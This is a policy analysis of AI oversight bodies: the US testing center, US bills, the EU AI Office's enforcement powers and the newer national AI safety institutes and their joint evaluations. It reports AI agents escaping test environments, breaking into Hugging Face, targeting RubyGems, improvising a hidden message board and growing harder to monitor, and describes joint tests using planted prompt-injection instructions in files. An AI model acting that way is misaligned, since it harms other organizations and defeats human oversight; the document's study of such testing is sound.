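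According to the report, the testers ran closed American models with their system-level safeguards switched off, which requires the company's agreement. But the report doesn't name the models, so readers can't compare the results with a particular company's safety claims. Because the UK institute took part, the report also doesn't show which government had this access.

The evidence on American models is less favorable to the center. Transformer says the center is widely thought to have some of the best technical talent in Washington, including Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI. But OpenAI's system card for GPT 5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that the UK institute found and none from the US center. The center may have reported flaws through channels that don't appear in system cards, concentrated on measuring what the models could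 do instead of attacking their safeguards, or had too few people to find much, and its reputation doesn't show which.

### Protection or control?

The administration has a reasonable case for some secrecy. A detailed report on how well an unreleased American model hacks could help a foreign government decide which model to steal, or show criminals which kinds of attack now work. That concern is weaker for Chinese models with public weights, which any foreign government can already test. The administration could therefore publish reports on Chinese models and hold back those on American ones purely for security reasons.

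Being closer to the White House could also give the center the prominence and money it has lacked inside NIST. OpenAI has urged policymakers to give the center more money and support.

The same publishing pattern also fits the critics' fear that officials will mute findings to suit the industry, because reports on Chinese models help American companies sell their products, while a bad report on an American model would hurt their sales. In March NIST (2026) listed the center's focus areas as spreading AI through the US economy, promoting American AI abroad, tracking competition with China, and helping deploy American AI securely and protect it from adversaries. A center with those priorities might publish only on Chinese models without anyone in the White House telling it to.

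One way to separate the two explanations is to see whether the center publishes information with little security value. It could say how many models it tested before release, how many days it had with each, and how many of its findings led to a fix, without naming a model or describing an attack. If the government keeps even these numbers secret, protecting sensitive details can't be the whole reason. The White House's secrecy about its voluntary testing framework is a bad sign.

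A Republican senator has also raised concerns about the halt. On 26 June, Ted Budd (2026) wrote to the national cyber director and the White House science director. He supported the NSA's role and the effort to protect critical systems, but argued that open findings help other researchers and that the center's reports had warned American businesses away from unsafe Chinese models. He asked the administration to let the center keep working alongside the security agencies and, "to the extent possible, allow its research to be published." The later reports on Chinese models meet part of that request, though there is no evidence that his letter caused them.

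The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) points out that in the classified process, the NSA's director both helps set the standard and decides which models meet it, and that no outsider with the right expertise can catch a mistake. It proposes that federally funded research centers with security clearance, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, check the assessments, while the agencies keep the final decision. These centers already work for the Defense Department and take no money from the developers. An extra assessor would slow the process but allow outside scrutiny of classified results without publishing them.

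### Why this is not mimicry

The US center is closer to the reverse of isomorphic mimicry. It has people who can test models but lacks many of the outward signs of a capable institution. It has no permanent director, no law that defines its job, little money and a shrinking public record.

The center's staff test models and write up what they find, but officials decide what to do for other reasons. Training wouldn't fix that, because the staff already have the skills. More money would let them test more models but wouldn't oblige anyone to read the results.

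The center could still become part of compliance theater even if its staff act in good faith. In September Trump asked AI companies to police themselves under a voluntary safety pact, and the administration hasn't said how it will monitor them. If a minister or a company later reassures the public that the government has tested a model, that may be true, but people may still not know whether the tests found a problem or whether anyone acted on it. The center's good reputation would make the reassurance more convincing.

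The center can also lose skilled staff, and some people have already left. Researchers who could earn far more at a company often accept a government salary because they expect to influence decisions and publish their work, but the center now offers them less opportunity to do either. If they leave, outsiders may not notice for a long time, since the usual sign would be worse reports.

This limits what the five tests can show about the center:

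| Task | What outsiders can see | What they can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Get access | Signed agreements, results from American models with safeguards off | Refusals, delays, time with each model |
| Test | Repeatable work on Chinese models | What it finds or misses in American models |
| Judge | Comparisons between models, with limits stated | Its advice on whether a release is safe |
| Act | Press accounts of two decisions | Fixes that companies made quietly |
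| Learn | General guidance on handling incidents | Its own mistakes |

The center may be doing well on several items in the right-hand column, which isn't a list of failures. Companies could fill in part of the column by crediting the center in their system cards, as they do the UK institute. But the center's good work on Chinese models isn't evidence about the rest of its work, because the administration chose what to release.

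The US government as a whole may be gaining oversight capability while the center loses influence, because the NSA has far more money than the center and deep expertise in hacking. The NSA's expertise in biological weapons or in models that deceive their testers is much less obvious, and the classified process in the June order measures only cyber abilities.

### Would new laws give the center too much to do?

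The bill that has advanced furthest would give the center a firmer legal basis but few new duties. In June the House Science Committee voted unanimously for the AI Security and Innovation Act, which would write the center into law and authorize $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Congress would still have to appropriate the money. The $20 million is less than the administration requested for 2027 and $6 million less than IFP's figure for a limited center.

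The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called the amount "insufficient". He offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, then withdrew it, saying that nobody yet knew the right figure. House rules also prevented the bill from authorizing more than $20 million, according to Transformer. Obernolte withdrew another amendment that would have removed the bill's cap on how many "critical technical experts" the center could hire.

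The statute would make the center harder to abolish and might help with recruitment. But it wouldn't have kept Burns in his job unless it also protected the director from dismissal.

Other proposals go much further. Obernolte and Lori Trahan drafted a Great American AI Act that would authorize $100 million, move the center out of NIST and have it license private auditors of AI models. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three more: Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, but none was law by 4 December.

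| Proposal | Main duties for government | What the center has now |
|---|---|---|
| AI Security and Innovation Act | Continue the center's current work under a statute | $10 million a year, half of what the bill would authorize |
| Great American AI Act (draft) | License and oversee private auditors | No licensing role |
| FRONTIER Act | Evaluate models and block dangerous ones, without binding federal safety standards | Voluntary agreements and no power to block |
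| MONITOR Act | Approve advanced models before release | Probably fewer than 70 staff, and no permanent head |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Put evaluators inside companies, and limit the growth of model capabilities where needed | The same staff, already short of money for their present work |

IFP's $84 million estimate helps us judge whether these duties would be premature load bearing. It covers only testing, advice and standards, not licensing, approvals or lawsuits. All the proposals except the AI Security and Innovation Act would therefore add work to a center that, by that estimate, has about an eighth of the money it needs for its existing work.

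Placing three of the SAFE AI Act's resident evaluators at each of five companies would cost about $5.3 million a year at IFP's rate, more than half of the center's appropriation, and those 15 people would make up over a fifth of its staff. Under the MONITOR Act, the regulator would have to decide whether to approve each advanced model even when its staff had run out of time, and the easiest course would be to check the company's paperwork and approve. Under the FRONTIER Act, staff without binding standards to apply would have to argue each time about what counts as dangerous.

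In theory, a new regulator would spare the center these duties, but it would compete with it for the same few specialists. Moving the center out of the Commerce Department would also be disruptive. Lawmakers have discussed moving it to the Energy, War or State departments, partly because Commerce's mission of promoting growth can conflict with safety.

However, the US government already decides whether to block frontier models, as it did in June, so rejecting these bills wouldn't remove that burden. It would leave the decisions to whichever officials have the president's attention. A law could require those officials to obtain the center's written assessment and respond to it before blocking or clearing a model. This would add fairly little work and would bring the center's expertise into the decision. The center could gain powers to license and approve models later, once it had shown it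 could handle these assessments.

Whether the center gets money and staff before its new powers begin matters more than which powers it ends up with. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start, which is enough time to hire people if the money arrives at the beginning. IFP notes that some of the money needn't wait for Congress, because the Commerce Department could shift existing NIST funds or use an account for one-time investments. Specialists on loan from other agencies could help for a few months, but IFP doubts that such stopgaps would be enough even for the limited center.

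## Can the EU AI Office use the powers it now holds?

The European Union has already done what the bills in Congress propose and given a regulator strong powers before knowing whether it would have the staff to use them. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Office has been able to demand documents and access to models from any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU. The unit that would examine those models had 36 people when the powers took effect. The UK institute has more than 100 technical staff but no power to compel anyone.

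### From a letter to a fine

The AI Act's rules on general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but the Commission had to wait a year before it could enforce them. 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article for the Chinese business news site Yicai, lists the four main powers that then began:

| Article | What the Commission can do | Reported use by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Demand documents and information | Requests in August and October |
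| 92 | Evaluate a model and demand access to it | None |
| 93 | Order corrective measures, including withdrawal of the model | None |
| 101 | Fine the company up to 3 percent of its yearly worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | None |

A case normally starts with a request for information. If a company ignores it, the Commission can send a second request and then fine the company for not answering, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Stan (2026) points out in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that refusing a request is punishable on its own. The Commission can therefore penalize a company for not answering without first proving that its model is dangerous.

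If the documents don't show whether a company is complying, the office can evaluate the model. Article 92 lets it request access to the model through the kind of interface customers use and, where necessary, to the source code. The office can also appoint outside experts to do the evaluation.

The Commission can require changes, but under Article 93 it can order a developer to reduce a systemic risk only after an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern. A systemic risk is a large-scale danger from the most powerful models. Lawyers can draft requests for documents and calculate fines, but ordering a developer to reduce such a risk also requires technical staff who can test the model first.

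The €15 million figure matters only for companies with turnover below €500 million, because above that level 3 percent of turnover is more. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of up to €600 million. Withdrawal is probably the bigger threat to a large developer, which would lose all its European sales of the model. As with Mythos 5.1 in Britain, though, the threat is weak if the model isn't on the market.

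### The evaluation unit and the whole office

*EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) is the source of the figure of 36, which describes the evaluation unit in late July. Two months later, the New York Times put the office's AI safety unit at about 40 people, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). The two figures probably describe the same unit, and a few new hires or rounding would explain the difference.

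The size of the whole AI Office doesn't show how many people enforce the AI Act, because the office also promotes AI in European industry and works on other laws and plans. AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026) describes 36 officials as the entire enforcement team at European level, but lawyers and policy staff elsewhere in the office can also work on a case.

The smaller number is still the right one for judging whether the office can examine a model. According to ChinaTechNews' *EU unveils global AI watchdog team as landmark AI Act takes effect* (2026), the Commission counts five kinds of systemic risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents; loss of control; hacking; harmful manipulation; and threats to fundamental rights. If 36 people were divided evenly, each risk would have about seven, including managers. Someone who can test a model's hacking skills usually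 can't judge whether its advice on growing a virus would work, so the unit can't simply move everyone to the most urgent case.

Eight think tanks and dozens of experts asked the Commission in an open letter to increase its staff to 160 by 2030, AI Founders reported in September. If they meant the evaluation team, the team would have to add about 31 people, almost its present size, every year for four years. The UK institute needed exemptions from ordinary civil service hiring to recruit specialists quickly, and the AI Office would be looking for the same specialists.

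AI Founders expects the office, with so few staff, to enforce selectively and in response to complaints instead of checking every company in turn. The office has prepared for this by opening separate channels for the public, for whistleblowers, and for companies that build products on someone else's model. The whistleblower channel could be especially valuable, because an employee may already know about a fault that outside testers would need months to find. But such channels are easy to set up, and they are evidence of oversight capability only if a tip leads the office to something it would otherwise have missed.

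### The first requests for information

Reports date the office's first use of its powers from different public confirmations. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026) gives 29 August, when Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, confirmed the information requests. TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026) gives 1 September, when the Commission discussed them at its midday press briefing.

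The best source for the date of the letters is Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, three weeks after the powers began. This is consistent with Euractiv's report on 26 August that the Commission had used its powers for the first time that week.

The office required some developers of the most advanced models to explain how they protect their models from theft, whether by people or by an AI. It also required them to explain how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release. Separately, the office asked more than 30 companies how they comply with European copyright rules. These companies either had not published the required summary of their training data or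 had not answered informal questions.

Virkkunen didn't name the recipients. She told Euractiv that the safety request had not gone to every provider because the Commission was already in close dialogue with some of them. Huxiu lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among the recipients, but none of the three immediately confirmed this to Euractiv.

The questions about outside evaluators are well chosen. The UK institute's findings are hard to assess because outsiders rarely learn what a developer did with them. The AI Office can now demand that information. By comparing several developers' answers, it could learn which ones fix the flaws that outsiders report and which release the model anyway, as a British peer said Anthropic had done with Fable 5. It could publish the pattern without disclosing any developer's secrets.

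However, a written answer is still a company's account of itself. Three civil society groups raise this problem in another open letter to EU leaders, supported by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell. According to Uuk's (2026) summary of the letter in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, the law's most demanding duties rest on what companies declare about themselves. The signatories want the EU to be able to check those declarations, such as how much computing a company used and its evaluation results. Without such checks, the office could end up like Power's auditors.

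In October the office sent a second round of requests, this time to OpenAI and Anthropic, about incidents over the summer in which their AI agents had escaped from tests and broken into other organizations' systems. It asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. Both companies had already supplied documents voluntarily, but the office considered them insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which retells a Euronews report.

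That last detail is one of the better signs so far. The office's staff evidently read the voluntary documents and found something missing. Both companies were cooperating, so an office that only wanted a complete file could have accepted what they sent.

By early December the companies had replied and the Commission was assessing their answers. Bloomberg's sources said it may open formal investigations in December or January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A spokesperson would say only that the Commission had sent requests for information.

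### What companies have to report

The AI Office depended on OpenAI to tell it about the most serious of the summer's incidents. In July, two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from "a company blog post", as 高 reported. OpenAI also notified the office. Both accounts can be true if the notice arrived at about the same time as the post or later.

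Article 55 requires developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents and possible corrective measures to the AI Office "without undue delay". act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* describes a template that the Commission published for these reports. The Commission says that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, which should make companies somewhat less reluctant to file.

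The harder question is what counts as serious. DLA Piper (2025) quotes the Act's definition, which covers an incident that leads to any of the following:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of duties that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The law firm notes that many of these terms are vague or undefined. A model that breaks into another company and steals data may not fit any of them neatly, even though a regulator would want to hear about it. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) concludes that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face break-in but that future incidents may fall outside the reporting duty.

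OpenAI seems to read the reporting duty narrowly. In September, independent researchers revealed that its agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software library, in May. They said the agents had tried to exploit a newly discovered security flaw. OpenAI replied that its agents had used the library for harmless tasks and that it couldn't confirm the attempted attack. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that OpenAI had not filed a formal report (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*). OpenAI also had not reported an incident in which its agents used a German-language website as an improvised message board.

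If the researchers were right about RubyGems, the office didn't hear of an attempted attack for about four months, and then heard of it from neither the company nor its own staff. The Commission had warned developers earlier in September to take incident reporting seriously. A list of worked examples would probably help more, because a company can agree with a warning and still decide that its own incident wasn't serious. The list could say that any unauthorized entry into another organization's computers counts as serious, even if it causes no lasting damage. Writing the list would take a few staff a few weeks and would make a later failure to report much harder to excuse.

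### Does the law cover a model in testing?

The companies have a second possible defense. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that developers use for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market. Most of the Act's duties also begin when a company places a model on the EU market. Huxiu calls this a structural gap, because the models that escaped were in internal testing.

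Stanciuc reports, citing people familiar with the Commission's plans, that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. In October, legal experts questioned whether the Act reaches that far. The argument may be easier to make about Sol, one of the two models that broke into Hugging Face. Stan describes Sol as OpenAI's flagship, and if OpenAI was already selling it in Europe, the company would find it harder to argue that the model existed only for research.

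If the courts accept the companies' reading, the office would have little authority over any model that a company uses only in-house, and would gain most of its authority only when a model went on sale. Stan includes evaluation before release among the August powers, but how useful that power is also depends on how the courts rule.

The office faces a difficult choice of first case. Losing in court would show developers the limits of its powers, but if it avoids that risk, they may infer much the same limits without a ruling. A case about a clear duty, such as answering questions truthfully, would be safer but would leave open how far the office's powers extend.

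### The missing national authorities

The AI Office supervises general-purpose models. National authorities must supervise most of the systems that companies build with those models, such as software that sorts job applicants or helps diagnose patients. Each member state had to designate its authorities by 2 August 2025 and notify the Commission of a single contact point.

By March 2026, only 8 of the 27 member states had notified a contact point, according to a European Parliament briefing. At most eight therefore met the deadline, and the other 19 were about seven months late. The count doesn't directly measure readiness. A government may have appointed an authority without notifying a contact point, and one that did notify may have supplied little more than a name and an address. Some of the 19 have probably notified one since March.

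At EU level, legal form ran ahead of function. The law assigned duties to 27 national systems of supervision, most of which had not completed even the first formal step. But isomorphic mimicry does not explain the national governments' delay well. Naming a contact point is one of the easiest ways to look compliant, so a government that cared mainly about appearances should have done it early. Disputes over which ministry gets the job, a crowded legislative calendar or lack of interest are better explanations.

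The EU has also reduced the immediate harm by postponing much of the work. An amending law moved the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems to December 2027 and those for AI inside regulated products, such as machinery, to August 2028. This gives governments time to hire before the heaviest duties take effect. The delay will help only if they use it, and their record on the first deadline isn't encouraging.

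Delays in setting up national authorities also affect the AI Office. Developers have to send some incident reports to those authorities as well as to the office, and the office may need local help to find out whom an escaped agent has harmed. If a country has no working authority, the office must either gather this information itself or go without it.

### Overload or an ordinary start?

If 36 evaluators are too few for these duties, the AI Office is a case of premature load bearing, in which an organization is given tasks before it can carry them out. The Commission's earlier digital laws give a rough idea of what a normal start looks like.

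The closest comparison is the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, because the Commission itself enforces it against the largest ones. The rules for those platforms began to apply in late August 2023. The Commission sent the social network X a formal request for information that October and opened proceedings that December. It fined X €120 million in December 2025, its first fine under the law, more than two years after the rules took effect. The AI Office sent its first requests after three weeks, compared with about seven under the Digital Services Act. If it opens investigations in December or January, it will be roughly as fast as the Commission was with X.

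Enforcement of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law, started unevenly. The law took effect in May 2018, and the French regulator fined Google €50 million the following January. The Irish regulator, which supervises many American technology companies because their European headquarters are in Ireland, didn't fine a large one until December 2020, when it fined Twitter €450,000. A slow first few months of enforcement under the AI Act would therefore be weak evidence about whether the AI Office can use its powers.

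By these standards, the AI Office has started at an ordinary or slightly quick pace. That may still be too slow for frontier models. X was still much the same service when the Commission fined it. If a case against OpenAI took as long, the decision would come in late 2028, when the models that escaped in 2026 would be mostly obsolete. A fine could still deter the company from similar conduct, but it couldn't make those models safer. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, has similarly accused the Commission of using working methods unsuited to such fast developments.

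The evaluators' workload is also about to grow. Until now they have mostly had to read documents, which lawyers and policy staff can help with. Formal investigations would require them to reconstruct how agents escaped, test whether new safeguards work, and defend their conclusions against two companies that understand the models far better. Two investigations with six evaluators each would occupy a third of the unit while other developers kept releasing new models. Outside contractors can do some of the testing, but the office's own staff would still have to judge the results.

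Early signs of overload would be visible from outside. The office might stop asking follow-up questions, accept a company's own tests because it had no time to run others, or let the safety cases wait while it pursued copyright summaries, which are easier to check. None of this has clearly happened yet, and the follow-up questions it asked in October suggest it isn't overloaded.

### The office's results so far

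The AI Office has already obtained information that the UK institute can't compel companies to provide. It asked two leading developers for more than they had volunteered, and both replied, though the Commission hasn't said whether the replies were complete. Companies can give up documents more easily than models, so the full test of the office's access powers will come when it asks for an unreleased model, or a version without safeguards, and the company's lawyers object.

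The office has no public testing record comparable to the UK institute's or the US center's. It has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model evaluations, but the appointment doesn't show what the unit can find. The office could start building a record by publishing a study of an open-weight model, which wouldn't require its legal powers. It could also test whether its evaluators can find deliberately planted flaws before a court case depends on their work.

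The AI Office's judgment is almost as hard to assess. The questions it sent were sensible, and it recognized that the first documents were inadequate. If it opens investigations, it should explain which facts persuaded it and how confident it is that the companies' new safeguards would prevent another escape. Outsiders could then compare that assessment with what the models later do.

No public evidence shows that the office has changed a release. Its powers might already be making developers more careful, but that effect is hard to separate from developers' own alarm at the summer's incidents and from pressure in Washington and London. The office can also learn from the unreported incidents. They exposed a weakness in the reporting rules that it can fix with clearer guidance, though it hasn't had long to do so.

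The most likely form of compliance theater is a settlement based only on documents. OpenAI and Anthropic could each submit a revised safety policy, and the Commission could announce that its concerns had been met, without anyone at the office having tested a model. It would be better if the office's evaluators obtained the models that escaped, recreated the test conditions, and checked whether the new safeguards hold.

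## Are the newer AI institutes copying a form or building a function?

Unlike the EU's AI Office, most of the newer institutes have no power to compel companies, and some have very few staff. Cavanaugh and Camilleri count ten other countries that have set up bodies like the UK institute, often with British help. Isomorphic mimicry is more likely among these institutes than anywhere else in AI oversight, because their governments had a famous example to copy and could get credit at summits for copying it.

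### Why governments founded them

Japan's institute came from both diplomacy and imitation. In December 2023, a month after the Bletchley summit, Prime Minister Fumio Kishida ordered officials to set one up, and it opened two months later inside a government IT agency. AISI Japan's *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート（AISI）について* (2026) presents it as a result of the Hiroshima AI Process, a G7 effort on AI rules that Japan had started in May 2023. The imitation became explicit in December 2025, when the ruling party urged the government to take the UK institute as its "benchmark" and Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi asked for a staff of 200 to match Britain's, according to slides from Japan's Cabinet Office (内閣府), *AISI機能強化の方向性（案）* (2026).

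Several other countries pledged to create an institute at a summit before they had one. Australia, Canada, Germany, Italy and South Korea all joined the Seoul agreement in May 2024. Centre for Future Generations' *The global AI safety institute network, explained* left these five out of its comparison of institutes later that year because they had announced so little detail. Australia announced its institute 18 months after Seoul. Germany decided to found one only in June 2026, and *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute* (Pralle, Frei and colleagues, 2026) describes "virtual beginnings" and an unsettled scope. Evidently, a government can pledge to create an institute without having to set it up soon or decide its purpose first.

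Singapore fits this account least well. Its institute grew out of the Digital Trust Centre, which opened in June 2022, 17 months before the UK institute.

Shared professional norms are more evident in how the institutes work than in why governments founded them. Staff at Japan's institute help run committees that write international AI standards, and the institutes' first joint guide to evaluation builds on one from NIST.

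### What they have

Published figures on funding and staff are incomplete. Japan's institute had 31 people in April 2026, including some who also worked elsewhere. For the other institutes, the author lists of a 2025 joint test give a rough idea of how many people did technical work. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) studied the joint tests and estimated the counts below.

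| Country | Money | People credited in the 2025 agent test | Example of technical work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | ¥380 million, then ¥8.8 billion a year later | 3 | Guides to testing, catalogue of known attacks |
| Singapore | S$50 million setup grant in 2022 | 12 | Moonshot, an open-source testing platform |
| Canada | C$50 million over five years from 2024 | 9 | Paper on what evaluators should disclose |
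| Australia | A$29.9 million, announced in 2025 | 14 | Its own tests in Mandarin Chinese |
| South Korea | No figure in the 2024 comparison | 7 | Experiments on model size and settings |
| Kenya | No figure in the 2024 comparison | 4 | Ten new tasks on fraud and phishing |

According to the Centre for Future Generations, Singapore's grant paid for a wider research center, and nobody knows how much of the money is left. Canada's funding averages C$10 million a year.

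There is little evidence that the newer institutes get early access to frontier models. Japan's institute signed a memorandum with Anthropic in October 2025, whose main terms cover exchanging information, developing tools and discussing trends, and don't mention unreleased models. Singapore signed a memorandum with Microsoft in June 2026 on ways to test frontier models (Lee, 2026, *Singapore, Microsoft to explore ways to test the safety of frontier AI*). Neither document shows what the company would share if it didn't want to.

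### The Japanese government's verdict on its own institute

Japan is the clearest case of copied form. According to slides from its Cabinet Office, the country's AI institute lacked the resources in April 2026 to build evaluation tools or evaluate models itself. It used the work of national laboratories but couldn't direct them. One of these laboratories made datasets for improving the safety of Japanese-language output, which the institute supplied to other countries under its own name. The institute also hired NEC and other contractors to build a tool that checks models for harmful answers, and published it under its own name. Mostly it produced guides for companies.

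A week earlier, AISI Japan's *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026) had used the words "we developed" about what was probably the same tool. Governments routinely hire contractors, and the report acknowledges that the institute still needs to "develop in-house capabilities for AI evaluation". But anyone who judged the institute by its publications would have credited it with engineering done by a contractor.

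The Cabinet Office had a reason to emphasize the institute's weaknesses, because it was seeking more money for the institute and a share in supervising it. The institute had also run some tests of its own in early 2025.

The explanation given in the slides is a shortage of money and staff. Extra money can test that explanation, as it did with the Indian schools, and Japan's institute is now getting much more. The supplementary budget for 2025 included ¥8.8 billion to strengthen the institute, about 23 times the ¥380 million of the year before. At the exchange rate in the slides, that is a rise from about £2 million to £44 million. Some of the money will go to research on robots and other projects outside the institute.

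The plan is to reach 60 staff within a year and 100 within three years, the latter being half the number Takaichi asked for. The institute is hiring researchers, and ministries are to lend it 13 officials for a year or two. The officials' jobs include accounting, foreign liaison, security policy and guidelines for particular industries, but none of their job descriptions mentions testing a model.

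The institute's duties are growing faster than its staff. They include benchmarks for health care, robotics, finance and education, support for product certification, a role in serious incidents, and evaluations of models' usefulness for making chemical and biological weapons. Officials and experts consulted on the plan asked the government to set priorities. Without priorities, the institute could face premature load bearing, which means being given tasks before it has the capacity to do them, and writing another guide would be the easiest way to show progress on each one. If the institute has run and published its own evaluation of a frontier model by 2028, its main problem was probably a lack of money.

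### When names mislead

Singapore's government created its institute by renaming an existing center, which is one of the usual signs of copied form. But the people at that center were already doing related work. By the time of the 2024 comparison, the institute had already tried to provoke harmful behavior in a frontier model, and it helped lead all three of the international joint tests.

Australians ran tests in two of the joint exercises in 2025, months before their government announced an institute. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) credits researchers at the national science agency, a university and several smaller organizations. Australia already had people who could test models, but they worked for other organizations. The institute will add to the country's oversight capability only if it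 hires such people or gives them steadier work, rather than just putting its name on their results.

The institutes' mandates also differ, despite the shared name. The UK institute concentrates on security threats, while the Japanese institute's stated purpose is to make Japan the easiest country in the world in which to develop and use AI.

### The joint tests

The network of institutes that governments agreed to form in Seoul has published three joint tests. These tests are the best public record of what most of its members can do.

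| Published | What the institutes tested | Who ran models |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B on three benchmarks | US, UK, Singapore |
| February 2025 | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 on harmful requests in ten languages, with a separate hacking test | Singapore, UK, Japan, Australia |
| July 2025 | AI agents on fraud and leaks in nine languages, and on hacking | Singapore, UK, Australia, France, South Korea, AI Office |

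For the February 2025 language test, the institutes began with about 700 English prompts covering privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and attempts to bypass a model's safeguards. Members translated the prompts into nine languages, and native speakers checked the machine translations. Singapore ran both models in every language on its Moonshot platform. Another model then evaluated the answers, and people at the institutes reviewed its evaluations in the languages they knew.

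*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) found that safeguards usually worked slightly less well in other languages than in English, though within roughly 10 to 15 percent. In some languages, including Kiswahili and Malay, models gave a warning and then supplied part of the harmful instructions. Human reviewers were essential because, as Adan and colleagues note, they disagreed with the automated judge on 18.9 percent of the Japanese answers and 15 percent of the Telugu ones.

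The agent test of July 2025 was harder. Each agent received 156 tasks per language, some of them openly criminal. In others, the user wanted something harmless, but a file the agent had to read contained a planted instruction to send money or private data to a stranger. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports average pass rates of about 46 percent for a larger closed model and 23 percent for a smaller open-weight one.

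An agent also failed if it refused a harmless task or couldn't work the tools, so these rates don't measure danger alone. In English, agents failed to carry out about 30 percent of the harmless tasks. The results came from one run in each language, and a difference of two percentage points meant only about three tasks.

The larger model did better in English than in other languages, but the smaller one did not. Automated judging was the weaker part of the exercise. Its verdicts differed from people's on 15 to 41 percent of tasks, depending on the judge and the language, and were usually too lenient. When an agent began a criminal task and then paused to ask a question, people failed it, but some automated judges passed it because the agent hadn't finished the task.

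Disagreement was generally highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. India isn't a member of the network, so no Indian institute helped test Telugu or Hindi.

### Did members learn to test, or only to attend?

Adan and colleagues recorded what each member did in the joint tests, and their tables show some learning. Four of the ten participants ran models in the language test, and six of nine did in the agent test five months later. In the language test, France and South Korea had only contributed material or checked answers, and the AI Office had mainly commented.

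The newcomers' work is better evidence than the count, because people who had come only to attend would not have done it. French staff noticed that the automated judge's instructions included identifying the type of task, which the testers already knew. They wrote a simpler version, added a question about failed tool use, and tried it on a model they hosted themselves. South Korean staff varied a setting that controls how random a model's answers are, with five runs at each of 11 levels, and found no significant effect on safety. They also found that larger models generally passed more often than smaller ones, with one unexplained exception.

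Other members progressed less, or regressed. Japan ran its own tests in the language exercise but only checked, translated and analyzed results in the agent exercise. Kenya went from checking Kiswahili answers to writing ten tasks and the tools they needed, but Singapore ran the tasks. Canada has no recorded model runs in any of the exercises, despite being a rich country with a funded institute.

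Adan and colleagues warn that members may have had roles the reports don't mention, and that Canada and Kenya may have agreed to specialize. They conclude that joint testing lets more countries take part more readily than it gives them control. That conclusion fits Kenya well but France badly, so what a member brings seems to matter as well as how the leaders divide the work.

The exercises are weak evidence about access to unreleased models, because the models that the reports name were all open-weight.

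### The network since 2025

After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the group dropped "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. It still has ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US. The UK coordinates it, according to Digital Watch's *Global network strengthens AI measurement and evaluation*. The US remains active, but NIST (2026) announced that its center would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the network.

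Members met in Seoul in July 2026 and completed their first guide to good practice. The guide covers choosing benchmarks, making results comparable, drawing out a model's full abilities, and keeping logs, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). But Adan and colleagues found no fourth joint test by October 2026, 15 months after the last one. This is a mild warning sign, because agreeing on a guide is easier than running a test, and without new tests nobody can see whether Kenya or Canada has started running models.

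Some cooperation has moved to pairs of countries. Japan and South Korea held their first joint technical workshop in October 2026, with 30 participants, according to 春夏冬's *日韓のAI安全機関が初の合同技術会合 2日間で30人、韓国側はマルチモーダル・レッドチーミングを紹介* (2026). The same month, Britain and Canada agreed to explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations, according to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026). A Canadian who spent six months running tests in London would probably learn more than by attending many workshops, but so far the two governments have agreed only to explore such exchanges.

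### The case for staying small

Few countries could afford a copy of the UK institute, and most would gain little from one. A small institute might do more good by testing what the large ones can't. The joint tests support this view, since they needed speakers of Japanese, Telugu and Kiswahili to reveal how unreliable the automated judges were in those languages. Japan's institute is now building a national benchmark for safety and security, as its director explained in *JAI-Trust* (村上 2026). That is a sensible choice, because the automated judge performed worst in Japanese.

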